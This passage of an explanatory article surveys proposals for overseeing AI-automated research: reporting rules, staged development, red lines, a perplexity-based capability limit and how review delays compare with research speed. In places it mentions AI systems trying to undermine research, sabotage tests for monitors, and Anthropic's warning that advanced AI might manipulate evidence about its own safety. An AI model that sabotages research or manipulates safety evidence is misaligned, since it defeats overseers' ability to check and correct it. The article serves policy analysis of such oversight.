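METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

### The programme of Chan and colleagues

Companies can rewrite voluntary policies whenever they like, so Chan and colleagues want governments to take on some of the oversight. Their September 2026 programme has three parts, the first of which is gathering information. Companies would report what limits their progress, how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how they decide to give AI a larger role, and any incidents. Outside evaluators might test AI systems before a company starts using them internally, or work inside the company all year, as the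 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

The second part comes closest to automation in stages. A government could allow further development only once safeguards such as reliable monitoring were in place, or after wider consultation. It could also set what Chan and colleagues call a "speed limit" on how much capability may rise in a given period. Data centre operators would prepare ways to pause particular research jobs, and companies would run some of the riskier work on networks with no outside connection. Governments could use prizes, tax incentives and grants of computing time to draw effort towards safety research and neglected diseases. They would also hold war games and tell one another how they would respond to a rival that suddenly scaled up its automated research.

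The third part would prepare institutions for an intelligence explosion that happens anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, learn to use AI safely in their own work, and pay for better defences against engineered diseases. Because powerful AI could help a government escape the checks on its power, citizens and courts would get tools to detect and contest unlawful uses.

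The programme lists options to consider. It doesn't specify how fast is too fast, or what share of missed sabotage attempts would be acceptable. A legislator could still start on the reporting rules immediately, and would need the resulting data to choose those numbers.

### What the law doesn't see

Product rules usually take effect when a company sells something, but an AI system that does research can change the course of AI development without leaving the company. Chan and colleagues found gaps in the reporting rules of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

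California's law, for example, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but they don't have to report what share of their research AI does. A company could therefore comply without revealing that this share had risen from 1% to 26% in five months, as it did at Anthropic.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could report. Several track what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help check one another's work. It can also widen the gap by producing far more to check while leaving fewer people who know the code well.

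Some of the measures are simple, such as the number of researchers, the share of spending that goes on compute, and a list of actions that AI may take without a person's approval. Others take more work. A company could recheck AI-written code to count the defects that each level of review missed, or record every attempt by an AI system to undermine the research. It could also compare AI working alone with AI working under human review. If the review no longer improved the results, the reviewers might have stopped contributing much. No single measure is reliable, but it would be a serious warning if defects and AI's part in major decisions both rose at the same time.

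Companies may refuse to publish figures that would help competitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But totals would hide the most important case, a single company that has automated far more of its research than the others. If AI did 15% of the research at four companies and 90% at a fifth, the average would be only 30%. Governments need figures for each company, even if they publish only the total.

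Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. Anthropic published these voluntarily, and it also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk teams. Unless a law requires such access, Anthropic can withdraw it and its competitors needn't offer it.

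### Red lines or transparency?

Some experts want firmer limits. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The people Field and colleagues interviewed were divided over red lines like this one, and even supporters expected difficulties.

One difficulty is that a line becomes less relevant as it becomes more precise, which a forecasting researcher called "an inherent struggle". "No autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but a harmless model could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it.

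Participants also doubted that anyone could check compliance. One researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Under a loose definition, even software that makes other programs run faster might count as self-improvement. Some participants feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

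The remaining problem was when to draw red lines, since governments may block useful work if they act too early, and a line drawn too late will be useless when they need it. A company researcher expected that AI might automate its own development and that this would be "not that big of a deal", in which case any line drawn today would look silly. A former company researcher was more positive, calling red lines the "dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see whether a simple rule has been broken.

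Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency, and five said so clearly, often before the interviewer asked. They wanted companies to report how much of their research AI does and to disclose more about their internal models. Rules could then change as people learned more, which seems wise because estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it.

In 2026 Anthropic redefined its threshold three times in five months, which supports the doubts about precision. But transparency isn't enough on its own, because a regulator with excellent figures still has to decide when to act. It will decide faster if it has already agreed on at least a provisional line. Transparency and red lines therefore work better together, with reports showing whether a company is near the line and whether the line is still in the right place.

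### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

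Their suggested yardstick, which came from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure appeals to regulators because it is a single number that a developer can calculate for any text, without writing new test questions whenever models master the old ones.

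Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This could defeat the limit's purpose, because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could keep improving its models this way while its official perplexity score barely changed.

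Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. Limits on training compute, the obvious alternative, could therefore also miss important advances. A combination of measures, including perplexity and performance on long practical tasks, would be harder to game, but developers would have to agree on how to weigh them.

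### What if a stage lasts only weeks?

Today's checks are slow compared with an intelligence explosion. The table shows how much progress would happen during each one, measured in months at the pace before AI began to speed up research.

| Check | Time it takes | Progress at twice the earlier pace | Progress at ten times the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report, as its policy requests | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
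| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 25 months |
| From the date of the models covered in Anthropic's August report to METR's published review | 16 weeks | 7 months | 37 months |
| Longest interval between Anthropic's risk reports | 6 months | 12 months | 5 years |

These checks are late but still useful at twice the earlier pace, but at ten times the earlier pace, METR's review would have described models that were behind by what used to be three years of progress.

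Stages can still work at that speed if the research waits for the review. Suppose each stage allows what used to be six months' worth of progress, which takes 2.6 weeks at ten times the earlier pace, and each review takes eight weeks. A full cycle then lasts 10.6 weeks, so AI advances about 2.5 times as fast as it used to. Even infinitely fast research would raise this only to 3.25 times, because review time would limit the overall pace. Research would pause briefly for each review.

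A company that does this alone could fall far behind. During one 10.6-week cycle, a rival that skipped the reviews and also worked at ten times the earlier pace would make two years of progress and pull ahead by a year and a half. Waiting is realistic only if competitors have to wait too, which raises the same verification problem as any pause.

AI could shorten the reviews, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of part of the assessment. But Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their safety. People can save time more safely by preparing the tests and agreeing on the pass marks before each stage begins. A rule could also stop a research job automatically if monitoring missed too many of the attempts planted to test it.

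What a company may do while a decision is pending matters even more. Anthropic's policy allows it up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks. That delay may be tolerable at today's pace, but if research became ten times faster, a company could make ten months' worth of progress before outsiders learned there was anything to review. If the company had to wait for approval instead, a slow review would delay its research, but the AI systems would not get further ahead of the people checking them.
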